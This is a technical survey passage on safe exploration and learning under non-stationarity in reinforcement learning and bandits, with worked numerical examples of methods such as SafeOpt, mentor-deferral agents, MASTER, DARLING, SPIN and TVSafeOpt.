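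Safety limits can speed up exploration. On a cart-pole task that rewarded only a successful swing-up, ActSafe learned enough in 1 million steps. OPAX, a similar exploration method without safety limits, needed 1.25 million because it also explored regions that were no use for the task.

### Expanding first or earning along the way

A separate expansion stage lowers reward at the start. Suppose the best certified policy earns 8 points per episode, and the best policy that expansion can reach earns 10. If the expansion stage takes 500 episodes and earns an average of 2, the learner ends it 3,000 points behind where it would have been with the certified policy. It then gains 2 extra points per episode, so it needs another 1,500 episodes to catch up. Expansion is therefore worthwhile for a machine that will run for years, but not for a short trial.

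StageOpt, described in the survey *Safe Learning and Optimization Techniques* (2021), also expands the safe region first and then looks for the best setting. SafeOpt does both in the same phase, and SOOPER adds an expansion bonus to the reward.

*Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) presents a method that switches between expanding the safe set and searching for the best setting, depending on which offers more information, because pursuing either goal alone causes problems. A learner that samples only for expansion works along the border until the set stops growing, then keeps measuring the border more precisely than necessary before it turns to the inside. A learner that samples only to find the best setting stops expanding the set once the inside looks better than the border, even if the best setting lies further out.

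The ActSafe experiments give some support to expanding the safe set before pursuing reward when rewards are rare. On the swing-up task, a learner that added an uncertainty bonus to the reward found a useful policy, but ActSafe found a better one. Learners that pursued reward alone, or that began by acting at random, found nothing useful. This is only one task, though, and the result depends partly on the weight given to the bonus. Expanding first is also harder to justify if the environment changes, because the safe set may shrink and the learner would then have to expand it again.

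### Why a learner cannot try everything

All these methods start with a safe region and some knowledge of how quickly conditions can change nearby. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study a learner that has neither. They assume it is *asymptotically optimal*, meaning that in any computable environment it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it is. This is a weak requirement, since a learner that has already wrecked itself meets it. Even so, they prove that such a learner will, with probability 1, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself.

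Suppose a learner has pressed a red button nine times without any benefit. Another possible world is identical to the true one so far, but there the tenth press brings the highest possible reward forever. If the learner never presses again, it sees the same things in both worlds, so it would miss the reward in the second. A learner that must become optimal in every possible world therefore has to press a tenth time. The same argument applies to every later press, so the learner presses the button infinitely often.

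The learner must also keep repeating every other behaviour it can describe. If one of these behaviours carries a fixed risk of destroying the learner each time, repeating it forever makes destruction certain, as it does for an epsilon-greedy learner with a fixed ε.

The proof has several premises, and they are not equally secure.

**The learner can rule nothing out.** The set of all computable worlds includes worlds that change in arbitrary ways, such as one where a button works differently on the tenth press. If the learner knew that the button never changed, nine presses would be evidence about the tenth. SafeOpt's slope limit and a certified fallback are also knowledge of this kind. Safe exploration methods use such knowledge to rule worlds out, so the theorem doesn't apply to them, but it shows what they would lose if their assumptions were wrong.

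The argument assumes that the true environment does not offer almost perfect reward forever. If it did, the learner could stop exploring because it would have little left to gain. Few real environments offer that much reward. Cohen and colleagues add that the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

The learner must have infinitely many recognisable opportunities to destroy itself, each with at least a fixed minimum chance of success. A chess program never has such an opportunity, so it counts as "incapacitated" under the theorem, although nothing is wrong with it. Cohen and colleagues argue that, for a robot in the open world, losing every means of self-destruction would be a serious loss of ability.

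Cohen and colleagues themselves doubt that asymptotic optimality is worth having. One of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, and because he never tried, he could never be sure that he was acting optimally. They show that a Bayesian agent, which weighs possible worlds by their probability, can sensibly stop exploring. In their example, one action gives a reward of 0.5 at every step. The other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. At first, trying the unknown action raises the expected average reward from 0.5 to about 0.59. After a failure at step 100, the chance that it will ever give a reward is 1 in 103, and another try is worth at most 0.46. The agent therefore gives up the action for good, which is right on its evidence even though it might be missing a higher reward.

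The theorem also gives no time frame. "Eventually" could mean within the first minute or in a million years, so the theorem can't be used to estimate the risk over a robot's working life.

### Asking a mentor

A learner that lacks knowledge can get it from a mentor. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which never explores by itself. It hands control to a mentor more often when it expects to learn a lot from watching. They prove that Mentee eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of handing over control falls to zero.

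Cohen and colleagues tested Mentee in a ten-by-ten grid where each cell had a 20 percent chance of being a trap, in which an agent would lose 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 7 percent of steps and scored higher than the mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that the proof doesn't guarantee Mentee's safety, because it could still enter a trap by acting on a wrong belief, even when it isn't exploring.

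Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, makes stronger assumptions and gets a regret bound that counts the damage from traps. The learner starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor's habits. The advisor must never take an action that destroys long-term value, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best action.

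The learner regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best policy for it. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action is safe as long as the true hypothesis is among them, because the advisor never does anything fatal. If not, the advisor acts instead, and the learner updates its beliefs. The advisor is a kind of fallback, but the learner defers to it when in doubt about the action itself, without forecasting whether a rescue would succeed.

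An advisor that picks the best action only once in a hundred tries is good enough, so the learner can end up far better than its advisor. If the planning horizon becomes 16 times longer, the bound on the average loss per step halves, and the learner asks for help about twice as many times in total.

However, the constants are large. With ten hypotheses, ten actions and an advisor that takes the best action a tenth of the time, the bound guarantees an average loss below 0.1 only for horizons beyond about 460 billion steps. This assumes that the theorem's unspecified constant is 1 and that ordinary mistakes carry the smallest possible penalty.

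Plaut and colleagues assume that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one, rather than requiring a list of possible worlds. If the two situations are a distance D apart, copying the action adds a risk of at most L·D, where L is a constant that the learner doesn't need as an input.

As an earlier section explained, even this learner must in general either keep asking or almost certainly cause a catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections and picks the safe action in each by a coin toss, so an answer in one section reveals nothing about the others. Suppose L is 1, there are 100,000 sections, and the learner asks 10,000 questions in a million steps. The learner never asks about at least 90 percent of the sections, and in those it guesses wrong half the time. A wrong guess carries an average risk of catastrophe of only 1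 in 400,000, but the learner's chance of surviving the run is about a third. A mentor who knows the coin tosses would certainly survive. If the run lasts a trillion steps, with 100 million questions and 10 billion sections, the learner's chance falls to about 1 in 240,000.

The mentor's policy in this example has no pattern to learn. If it comes from a class that an ordinary learner could master, the following method works:

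1. Use an ordinary learning algorithm to predict the mentor's action.
2. Find the most similar earlier situation in which the mentor took that action.
3. If it is further away than a threshold, ask the mentor. Otherwise take the predicted action.
4. Ask at random now and then as well, to keep improving the predictions.

The learner can now make unsupervised mistakes only in familiar situations, where each mistake carries little risk. The designer sets a smaller threshold for longer runs. Longer runs may contain more mistakes, but the risk of each one shrinks faster than their number grows, so the total added risk of a catastrophe falls towards zero.

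Avoiding catastrophes doesn't by itself earn any reward, and in 2024 Plaut and colleagues left open whether a learner could both avoid catastrophes and earn reward. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues answered this for environments with irreversible actions, no resets and infinitely many states, proving that the learner's average reward approaches the mentor's while it asks the mentor for help less and less often. Unlike Kosoy's learner, theirs isn't guaranteed to outperform the mentor.

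Learning becomes very slow when a state has many variables. With n variables, the bounds on the average loss and on the rate of asking both shrink roughly as

T^(−1/(2n + 2))

where T is the number of steps. To bring this factor down to 0.1, the learner needs 10,000 steps with one variable and 10²² with ten. Plaut and colleagues suggest that records from before the start of learning could reduce the number of questions considerably.

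The method also needs a reliable measure of similarity. A learner that mistakes an icy road for a wet one will not ask for help when it should, and Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly is an open problem. Their 2024 theorem allows the danger of an action to vary from step to step but requires the mentor's policy to stay fixed. If the road freezes and the mentor still brakes as if it were dry, the learner can meet the theorem's guarantee and still crash as often as the mentor does.

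## Exploring for reward while the environment changes

A learner in a changing environment has to keep exploring even when no action can do lasting damage (see the first section). How much it should explore depends on how the environment changes.

### How a settled learner misses an improvement

Suppose a delivery robot chooses between two corridors by the optimistic rule from the first section, with rewards between 0 and 1 and c set to √2. The left corridor averages 0.5 and the right one 0.2. After 10,000 trips, the robot tries the right corridor about once every 300 trips. After 100,000 trips, it tries it only about once every 3,300, because the bonus for ignorance grows slowly. If the right corridor then improves to 0.9, the robot may make thousands of trips before it finds out, losing 0.4 in reward on each. It would notice a decline in the left corridor much sooner, because it uses that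 corridor on almost every trip.

*Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits* (Zhang, 2026) shows that an agent must keep checking its options even when rewards are less noisy. Without noise, a single trial reveals an option's exact value, but that value may change later.

Suppose there is no noise and the robot tries the right corridor once every m trips. Over 100,000 trips, it loses up to 0.3 × 100,000/m = 30,000/m points on these checks. An improvement goes unnoticed for m/2 trips on average, which loses another 0.4 × m/2 = 0.2m points. The total loss is smallest when m is about 387, where it is 155 points. If the corridor improves and gets worse again ten times, the best interval is about 122 trips and the total loss is about 490 points. In a fixed world without noise, the robot would lose only 0.3 points, on its single trip to the right.

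### Dynamic regret and the variation budget

Ordinary regret compares a learner's total reward with that of the best fixed choice, so it is a weak standard when the best option changes. Suppose the left corridor gives a reward of 1 and the right one gives 0 for the first half of the trips, and then they swap. A robot that always goes left gets only half the possible reward, but its regret is zero because no fixed choice does better.

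Dynamic regret counts the missing half as a loss, because its standard is the best option at each moment:

dynamic regret = Σ over t of [ μ*ₜ − μₜ(aₜ) ]

where μₜ(a) is the average reward of option a in round t, μ*ₜ is the highest of these averages and aₜ is the option the learner chooses.

If the averages could change arbitrarily in every round, no learner could keep this low. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2014), in *Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in a Multi-Armed-Bandit Problem with Non-stationary Rewards*, therefore limit the total change by a variation budget V:

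Σ over t of max over a of |μₜ₊₁(a) − μₜ(a)| ≤ V

A corridor uses 0.5 of the budget whether its average drops from 0.9 to 0.4 overnight or falls by 0.00001 on each of 50,000 trips. If several options change at the same time, only the largest change counts. Because a few large changes can use as much of the budget as many small ones, some results also use L, the number of stretches within which nothing changes.

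### The least that any learner must lose

Besbes and colleagues prove a lower bound on dynamic regret by constructing an environment that is about as hard as the budget allows. For a small number of options, the argument goes as follows:

1. Divide the T rounds into blocks of n rounds. In each block, one option, picked at random, pays ½ + ε on average, and the others pay ½.
2. Set ε to about 1/√n. Noise then hides the difference so well that no learner can reliably find the better option before the block ends. Earlier blocks don't help, because each pick is independent.
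3. The learner therefore loses about n × ε = √n points per block. Over all T/n blocks, it loses about T/√n.
4. Shorter blocks increase this loss, but every new block uses up ε of the budget. The shortest blocks that fit within V have a length of about (T/V)^(2/3).

With blocks of that length, the loss is of order V^(1/3)·T^(2/3). For K options, the full bound is of order (KV)^(1/3)·T^(2/3).

For 100,000 rounds and a budget of 1, each block lasts about 2,150 rounds, the better option is ahead by only 0.02, and the total loss is about 2,150 points. With a budget of 10, the loss is about 4,640. Without change, it is √T, or about 316. These figures omit constants, but with a budget of 1, 46 small changes can multiply the unavoidable loss by about seven.

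If the budget grows in proportion to the number of rounds, the loss does too, so the average loss per round does not approach zero. This happens, for example, when the average rewards drift randomly at a constant rate.

A few abrupt changes are easier to handle. If 100,000 rounds consist of ten unchanging stretches of 10,000, a learner that starts afresh in each one loses about √10,000 = 100 points per stretch, or 1,000 in total. For L stretches in T rounds, the loss is of order √(LT).

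### Forgetting at a steady rate

A learner in a changing environment has to discard old data or give them less weight. Keeping too much biases its estimates with outdated results, while keeping too little makes them noisy. This forgetting is deliberate, unlike the accidental forgetting of neural networks.

A *sliding window* keeps only the results from the last w rounds. In each round, the learner drops the oldest result, recalculates every option's average, adds a bonus based on how many of that option's trials are still in the window, and picks the option with the highest total. When an option has no trials left in the window, the learner has to try it again, so exploration continues indefinitely.

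Cheung, Simchi-Levi and Zhu (2019), in *Learning to Optimize under Non-Stationarity*, study options whose rewards depend on d shared features. Up to logarithmic factors, their bound on the dynamic regret of a sliding-window learner is

wV + dT/√w

The first term comes from outdated data, and the second comes from noise. The table gives both for one feature, a budget of 1, and 100,000 rounds.

| Window (rounds) | Cost of outdated data | Cost of noise | Total |
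|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 10,100 |
| 500 | 500 | 4,472 | 4,972 |
| 2,154 | 2,154 | 2,154 | 4,309 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 316 | 100,316 |

The last row describes a learner that never forgets. Its bound is useless because no learner can lose more than 100,000 points in 100,000 rounds when rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Touati and Vincent (2020), in *Efficient Learning in Non-Stationary Linear Markov Decision Processes*, found an error in the proof of this bound, and three later papers had repeated the error. The original argument still holds with one feature, as in the table. With several features, their corrected bound grows as V^(1/4)·T^(3/4), which is about 5,600 in the example instead of 2,150. Hu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Regret for Non-Stationary Linear Bandits via Misspecification Reductions*, later recovered the better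 rate with a different method, which restarts at regular intervals and must be given the budget.

*Discounting* gradually reduces the weight of old data. A result from k rounds ago has a weight of ηᵏ, with η slightly below 1. If η is 0.99, the weight halves every 69 rounds, and all the data together never count for more than 100 fresh results. If an option's data are worth ten fresh results, they are worth one after 230 rounds without a trial, so the bonus grows.

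Touati and Vincent discount older data in reinforcement learning with states, where both the rewards and the dynamics can change. Before each episode, their algorithm works backwards from the last step and estimates the value of each action from all past episodes, giving recent ones more weight. It then adds a bonus for uncertainty and takes the actions with the highest totals.

*Scheduled restarts* erase the learner's memory at fixed intervals. Besbes and colleagues do this with Exp3, an algorithm that makes random choices:

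1. Give every option a weight of 1.
2. Pick an option at random. Most picks follow the weights, but a share γ is spread evenly over all options.
3. Divide the reward by the probability of that pick, to make up for options that the learner rarely tries, and raise the option's weight accordingly.
4. After a set number of rounds, return all weights to 1.

With two options, a budget of 1 and 100,000 rounds, the formulas give a restart about every 2,400 rounds and a γ of about 0.018. The method's regret matches the lower bound except for a factor that grows very slowly with the number of options. Restarts also increase the number of exploration rounds from order √T to order T^(2/3).

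Wei and Srivastava (2021) proved in *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* that sliding windows, discounting and periodic restarts can all achieve the best possible rate for a given variation budget when the options share no features.

### Waiting for evidence of a change

A learner with *change detection* keeps its data until a statistical test indicates that something has changed. The test needs data on every option, including those the learner has given up. Gerogiannis, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments*, therefore add forced trials to an ordinary learner. Their method, DAL, works as follows:

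1. Try each option in a small test set once.
2. Let the ordinary learner choose for a fixed number of rounds, then repeat step 1.
3. After each forced trial, look for a point in that option's forced results where the average before differs from the average after.
4. If a difference is too large to be chance, reset the learner and clear the records.

Suppose each trip through a corridor earns 0 or 1, and each corridor gets a forced trial every 100 rounds. The right corridor has paid off in 20 percent of its 50 forced trials so far, and then its true rate rises to 90 percent. With a common detection threshold for a run of 100,000 rounds, the test typically needs about 15 more forced trials, or 1,500 rounds, to detect the change. If the rate rises only to 30 percent, the test will probably never detect it, because 50 trials are too few to estimate the old rate precisely. DAL's guarantee therefore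 requires changes large enough to detect and far enough apart for the learner to collect data between them.

### Which method suits which kind of change

Sliding windows and discounting suit gradual change, which makes old data lose value at a fairly steady rate. They do worse when long quiet periods separate abrupt changes, because they keep discarding data that are still useful. Wei and Luo (2021), in *Non-stationary Reinforcement Learning without Prior Knowledge*, note that a fixed window, discount factor or restart interval gives at best a bound of order L^(1/3)·T^(2/3), even if the learner knows L. For ten stretches in 100,000 rounds, that is about 4,640 points, compared with 1,000 for a learner that restarts only when something changes. Change detection is therefore the better choice for rare, abrupt changes.

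When changes recur, however, old data can become useful again. In one simulation by Besbes and colleagues, the average rewards of two options followed opposite sine waves, so the best option in the first third of the run was also the best in the last third. Their method had erased what it learned in the first third and had to find the better option again. Its regret grew roughly as T^0.70, close to the theoretical rate of T^(2/3).

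If the cycle is known, the designer can include its phase in the state. A program that sends taxis to places to wait could keep separate estimates for the hours before and after the last train. It would still need to discount old data, because the timetable can change.

### When nobody knows how much will change

The best window length depends on the variation budget, which designers rarely know. Cheung and colleagues show that a learner can set the window without knowing the budget, but the bound then grows as (V + 1)·T^(2/3). For a budget of 10, the bound is about 23,700 points instead of 4,640, and above a budget of about 45 it exceeds the most that any learner can lose. They also propose a second bandit algorithm that tries different window lengths, but these trials lose reward too.

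Zhang shows that some of this loss is unavoidable. A learner that rarely checks its other options loses a lot if one improves, but frequent checks waste reward if nothing changes. Even without noise and with at most one improvement, no single policy can in every case match a learner with the right budget. In the worst case, it does worse by a factor of order (T/K)^(1/4), which is about 15 for K = 2 options and T = 100,000 rounds.

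Wei and Luo's method, MASTER, needs no prior knowledge of the amount of change. It turns an ordinary optimistic learner into one for changing environments:

1. Start a block of 2ⁿ rounds, with n increasing from one block to the next.
2. Schedule copies of the learner. One runs for the whole block, and shorter ones, with lengths of 1, 2, 4 and so on, start at random times.
3. In each round, let the shortest copy scheduled for that round choose and learn from the result. The longer copies wait.
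4. Restart if a copy's average reward is far above the lowest optimistic estimate so far in the block, which indicates an improvement. Also restart if the block's average reward is far below the estimates, which indicates a decline.

In a typical case, a block of 1,024 rounds has on average two copies that last 256 rounds and 16 that last four rounds. Each new copy starts without data, so it tries options that the longest copy may have stopped trying. Short copies are meant to detect large changes quickly, and longer ones to detect smaller changes.

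Up to logarithmic factors, Wei and Luo's bound is

dynamic regret ≤ min{ √(LT), V^(1/3)·T^(2/3) + √T }

No method could achieve a better rate, even if it were given L and V. Suppose the rewards change abruptly nine times in 100,000 rounds, using a budget of 5. The first expression gives 1,000 and the second 4,000. If the rewards instead drift slightly in every round, using a budget of 1, the first gives 100,000 and the second about 2,470. The bound is the smaller figure in each case, even though the learner isn't told which kind of change it faces.

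### MASTER at realistic horizons

The bound omits constants and logarithms, and these turn out to be enormous. Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli (2024), in *Is Prior-Free Black-Box Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning Feasible?*, examined the thresholds that trigger a restart. To detect an improvement, MASTER compares the difference between two quantities that lie between 0 and 1 with a threshold of at least

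54·(log₂ T + 1)·ln T / √T

For 100,000 rounds, this threshold is about 35, but the difference can never exceed 1. The test can succeed only in runs of more than 1.24 billion rounds. With the settings that Wei and Luo proposed for bandits, even a problem with two options needs at least 143 billion rounds. The test for a decline has a threshold a third as high, so by the same formula it could succeed in runs of about 80 million rounds or more.

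With its constants included, the regret bound exceeds the number of rounds for any run of up to 4 × 10¹⁴ rounds, so it guarantees nothing for runs of that length. A controller that acts ten times a second would need more than a million years to complete that many rounds.

Gerogiannis and colleagues also tested MASTER on problems with five options. It declared no changes in any setting during runs of 100,000 rounds. On problems with moderate changes, it performed much like a learner that had a 5 percent chance of restarting each round. Methods with change detection consistently did better. On a problem with ten moderate changes, one of them declared 8.3 changes on average, but only 1.2 when the changes were small.

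That method used forced trials, and two similar methods without them had even lower regret. In these tests, the learner's own exploration was apparently enough to reveal most of the changes that mattered. Changes were frequent in many of the runs, so the learner had little time to settle. Forced trials should be more useful after a long period without changes, when a learner like the robot in the corridors hardly ever checks its other option.

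### A flaw in the proof and a possible replacement

The objections from 2024 concerned the size of the constants and left the rate intact. In 2026, *DARLING* (Gerogiannis, Huang and Veeravalli) reported an error in the proof. At the beginning of a block, MASTER decides at random when the shorter copies will start. A restart can end the block early, and whether that happens depends partly on which copies MASTER has scheduled, so the probabilities of these starts change given that the block is still running. A central lemma considers only rounds before the block ends but still uses the original probabilities. Gerogiannis and colleagues doubt that the error is easy to fix. It leaves Wei and Luo's bound without a valid proof but does not show that the bound is false.

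The same paper proposes a replacement, also called DARLING, which applies the idea behind DAL to reinforcement learning with states. An ordinary learner controls most episodes. At regular intervals, DARLING runs a *probing episode* of random actions and uses the data only to detect changes. Statistical tests monitor the average reward and the probability of each next state for every action in every state. If any test indicates a change, the learner starts over.

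With a suitable ordinary learner, DARLING's dynamic regret over T episodes is of order

√(S·A·H³·N·T)

up to logarithmic factors, where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, H is the number of steps per episode and N is the number of changes. This matches a lower bound that Gerogiannis and colleagues prove for abrupt changes, so no method could achieve a better rate.

The proof requires enough time between changes, and it requires random actions to reach every state with at least a fixed probability, which can be very small in practice. If reaching a state takes ten steps, each with one right action out of four, only about one probing episode in a million reaches it, so a change there could go unnoticed for a very long time.

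DARLING did well in experiments, almost all of which violated the conditions of the proof. Gerogiannis and colleagues ran it for 50,000 episodes on ten benchmarks, with up to 659 abrupt changes on average. It earned more reward than every other method they tested, including MASTER, and did well under gradual drift. DAL also outperformed earlier methods in nine kinds of bandit problem.

Both methods assume that the learner can try any action it needs to test. If some actions are dangerous, a fallback has to override the learner's attempts to test them, and the learner gets no data on whether those actions have become better or safer.

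## Keeping the safety guarantee valid while the environment changes

A certificate describes the fallback under the conditions in which it was measured or modelled. After its first burst of acceleration, the car in the earlier example was moving at 10.2 metres per second with 10.99 metres left before the wall. The check allowed this because the fallback brakes at 5 m/s² on a dry road and would stop the car in 10.40 metres. If rain has cut the braking to 4 m/s², the fallback needs 10.2²/8 = 13.0 metres, and the car hits the wall at about 4 metres per second. The arithmetic was correct and the fallback braked as hard as the road allowed, but the check still used the braking figure for a dry road.

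The designer could have used the wet-road braking figure of 4 m/s² from the start. Twelve metres from the wall, the car's speed limit would then be √(2 × 4 × 12) = 9.8 metres per second, instead of 11.0. The limit would be about 11 percent lower at every distance from the wall, even on dry days. Allowing for ice, with braking of 1 m/s², would lower the limit at twelve metres to 4.9 metres per second. Allowing for every conceivable road, including one with no grip at all, would lower it to zero, and the car could not be driven.

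### Why no method is safe against every change

Even parking the car would not be enough if the environment could change in any way at any time. The argument takes five steps:

1. Whatever a learner knows about its environment comes from the past.
2. Take two worlds that have been identical up to now. In one, the road stays dry. In the other, it turns to ice in the next instant.
3. The data are the same in both worlds, so any method takes the same action in both, or picks among actions with the same probabilities.
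4. If that action relies on the brakes, it causes a crash in the second world. If the method never relies on the brakes, choose a different second world in which its cautious action is the fatal one. A parked car, for example, rolls downhill if the handbrake fails.
5. If every change is possible, every action has such a world. No method is safe in all of them.

Assuming that a safe action always exists doesn't help much when the environment changes. Suppose a new coin toss at each step decides which of two actions is fatal, and the learner isn't told the result. It survives ten steps with a probability of 1 in 1,024, while somebody who knew the tosses would certainly survive. The learner fails in the "Heaven or Hell" problem because it knows too little at the start, but here it can fail even if it knew everything about the environment one step earlier.

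*Event-Triggered Safe Bayesian Optimization on Quadcopters* (Holzapfel, Brunzema and Trimpe, 2024) therefore calls guaranteeing safety under arbitrary change an ill-posed problem. It follows that every guarantee has to rule out some changes by assumption, but not that a violation is likely. Four kinds of assumption are common.

- **A bounded rate of change.** Suppose the car's braking can weaken by at most 0.1 m/s² per second. If the controller has just measured 5 m/s², the fallback stops the car within 10.55 metres even if the braking weakens as fast as possible on the way. The state with 10.99 metres left is still recoverable. If the measurement is more than about two seconds old, it no longer is.
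- **A predictable trend.** If brake pads wear by about the same amount every month, the check can use next month's figure instead of last month's. Tomashevskiy forecasts the coming conditions and sets the safety limits from the forecast. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* also treats a state as unsafe if conditions will probably change faster than the learner can adapt, and calls for intervention before that happens.
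- **A warning signal.** At 12 metres and 10 metres per second, the car can still stop if it starts to brake at least 0.21 seconds before the road gets wet. After the burst of acceleration, it needs 1.07 seconds. A tenth of a second of extra speed makes the necessary warning five times as long.
- **Spare margin in the fallback.** If the car at 10.2 metres per second always keeps 2.6 metres more than its dry stopping distance, it can survive a sudden drop to 4 m/s² without any warning, but not a drop to 3.

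### Forecasting the fallback too

A smooth trend is the main assumption of Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*. They consider a program that may replace a known safe policy, such as a doctor's rule for insulin doses, only with one that is at least as good. The existing policy serves as both baseline and fallback. For a future episode, they require

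P(value of the new policy ≥ value of the existing policy) ≥ 1 − α

In a fixed environment, the program could estimate the existing policy's value from old records, but in a changing one it has to forecast that value as well as the new policy's. Suppose the existing policy's score rose steadily from 46 to 64 points over the last ten episodes, while the new policy would have scored 60 in each. The new policy beats the existing policy's average of 55, but if both trends continue, the existing policy will score 66 in the next episode, and switching would make the patient worse off.

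One way to limit such drift is to limit changes in the environment itself. Suppose that, from one episode to the next, the probabilities of the next states after any action change by a total of at most ε_P, and average rewards change by at most ε_R. Chandak and colleagues prove that the value of any fixed policy then changes per episode by at most

γ·R_max·ε_P / (1 − γ)² + ε_R / (1 − γ)

where R_max is the largest possible reward. With γ at 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, unchanging rewards and ε_P at 0.001, this is 0.99 × 0.001 / 0.0001 = 9.9. No policy can earn more than 100, so after 11 episodes the bound no longer excludes anything.

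Chandak and colleagues call the bound tight, but their example uses a discount factor of 0, which removes the term for the dynamics. That term is still fairly tight. Suppose a machine earns 1 point per step until it breaks, the discount factor is 0.99, and the risk of breaking rises from 0 to 0.0005 per step. The probabilities of breaking and of surviving each change by 0.0005, for a total of 0.001. The machine's value falls from 100 to 95.3, a drop nearly half as large as the bound allows. Such a small change in the dynamics has this much effect because the risk recurs at every step.

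Chandak and colleagues therefore make an assumption about the values themselves: each policy's value follows a smooth curve over time, such as a sum of a few sine waves, plus independent noise. Their algorithm, SPIN, uses the curve as follows:

1. Split the records of past episodes into two parts, one for finding a new policy and one for testing it.
2. For each past episode, estimate what another policy would have earned. If the policy in use took an action with probability 0.5 and the other would take it with probability 0.8, the reward that followed counts 1.6 times.
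3. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the coming episodes.
4. Flip the signs of the errors around the curve at random, refit the curve and forecast again. Hundreds of repetitions show how far off the forecast could be.
5. Using the first part of the data, search for the policy with the highest pessimistic forecast.
6. Using the second part, compare the new policy's pessimistic forecast with the existing policy's optimistic one. Switch only if the new policy's is higher. Otherwise keep the existing policy and collect more data.

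The data split is necessary because a search through many policies tends to find one that did well on the available data only by luck. If the total allowed error is 5 percent, each of the two forecasts in step 6 is allowed 2.5 percent. The proof shows that the forecast intervals reach the intended accuracy as the number of episodes approaches infinity, so the guarantee is approximate for any finite record. SPIN also reuses test data in later tests, which saves data but makes the tests less independent than they should be.

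### Slow change can mislead more than fast change

Chandak and colleagues tested SPIN on a simulated recommendation system in which the user's interests followed a seasonal cycle. They compared it with a similar method that treats the environment as fixed and averages over past episodes, and with a version of SPIN without the safety test. The target was a violation rate of at most 5 percent, where a violation means using a policy worse than the existing one. Each cell gives the violation rate in percent, then the improvement over the existing policy.

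| Speed of change | SPIN | Method that assumes no change | Forecasts without a safety test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0; 0.62 | 0.0; 0.85 | 9.4; 0.73 |
| 1 | 4.7; 0.28 | 19.8; 0.12 | 37.6; 0.22 |
| 2 | 6.4; 0.21 | 15.3; 0.07 | 40.2; 0.16 |
| 3 | 6.6; 0.18 | 11.9; 0.07 | 38.6; 0.19 |

In the fixed environment, the method that assumes no change was safe and improved more than SPIN. Its violation rate was highest under the slowest change, at almost four times the target. Chandak and colleagues explain that faster change makes the rewards fluctuate more, which makes the method's estimates less certain, so it keeps the existing safe policy more often. Under slow change, the data look steady enough that the estimates have low uncertainty even when they are wrong. The violation rate measures how often a policy was worse than the existing one, not by how much, so slow change didn't necessarily do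 more harm in total.

SPIN slightly exceeded the 5 percent target at the two higher speeds. These figures are averages over 1,000 settings of each algorithm's parameters, including many in which SPIN's curve could not match the true trend. Averaging is a harsher test than reporting the best setting, and its results are closer to what a user would get.

The other test used a simulator of type 1 diabetes that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved. Each episode was one day, in 1,440 one-minute steps, and the patient's insulin sensitivity and other traits moved back and forth between two known profiles. The program adjusted two numbers in a standard formula for the insulin dose before a meal. SPIN and the method that assumes no change improved the treatment by similar amounts, but only SPIN kept violations near the target. The other method sometimes found better doses than SPIN, but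 it also used worse ones, which cancelled the gain.

SPIN does not cover sudden jumps, such as damage to a robot or a new sensor. It also requires that the learner's actions don't influence the change, which excludes a motor that wears faster when the learner drives it harder. Step 2 needs past policies to have given every action some minimum probability. An override gives the actions it blocks a probability of zero, so SPIN can evaluate only candidates that never take those actions either. And because the standard drops when the existing policy gets worse, a candidate can meet it while both policies become dangerous. For example, if an illness makes the doctor's dose harmful, a slightly less harmful dose passes.

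### Letting certificates expire

A limit on harm itself doesn't change with the fallback. *Safe Time-Varying Optimization based on Gaussian Processes with Spatio-Temporal Kernel* uses such a limit and adapts SafeOpt, the method that expands from one safe setting to its neighbours, to a changing environment. SafeOpt never removes a setting from the safe set, even though a safe setting can become unsafe when the environment changes. The new algorithm, TVSafeOpt, can remove settings from the set.

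The method assumes a known limit on how much any setting's safety score can change per step. At each step, it widens the previous interval for each score by this amount in both directions, then keeps only the part that fits the latest Gaussian process estimate. A setting stays in the safe set only if the interval's lower bound, minus one more step of possible change, meets the safety threshold.

In the earlier example, the drone's score must stay above 0.4 and changes by at most 2 per unit of the setting x. The drone scored 0.9 at x = 0.3. Suppose the score at each setting can also change by up to 0.02 per flight, and the drone collects no further data that would narrow the bound.

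| Flights since the measurement | Lower bound on the score at 0.3 | Safe set extends to |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.44 |
| 20 | 0.50 | 0.34 |
| 25 | 0.40 | Nothing certified |

After five flights, the best setting, x = 0.5, is no longer in the safe set. To prevent this, the drone has to keep measuring nearby settings. TVSafeOpt does this without a separate rule, because it always tries the most uncertain of the useful settings, and uncertainty grows as the data ages. In a changing environment, a learner has to keep exploring to maintain its safe set, even if it isn't seeking a higher reward.

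If the safe set becomes empty, TVSafeOpt stops. A flying drone or an operating plant still needs some setting, so the designer has to supply a separate fallback.

If the limits on change are correct and the starting settings are safe, then with high probability every setting in the safe set is safe at every step. TVSafeOpt also finds a nearly optimal setting once the environment stops changing, but there is no such guarantee while it is still changing. The limits are hard to estimate, so a practical version omits them and uses only the Gaussian process to describe how fast scores change. The safety theorem therefore does not cover this version.

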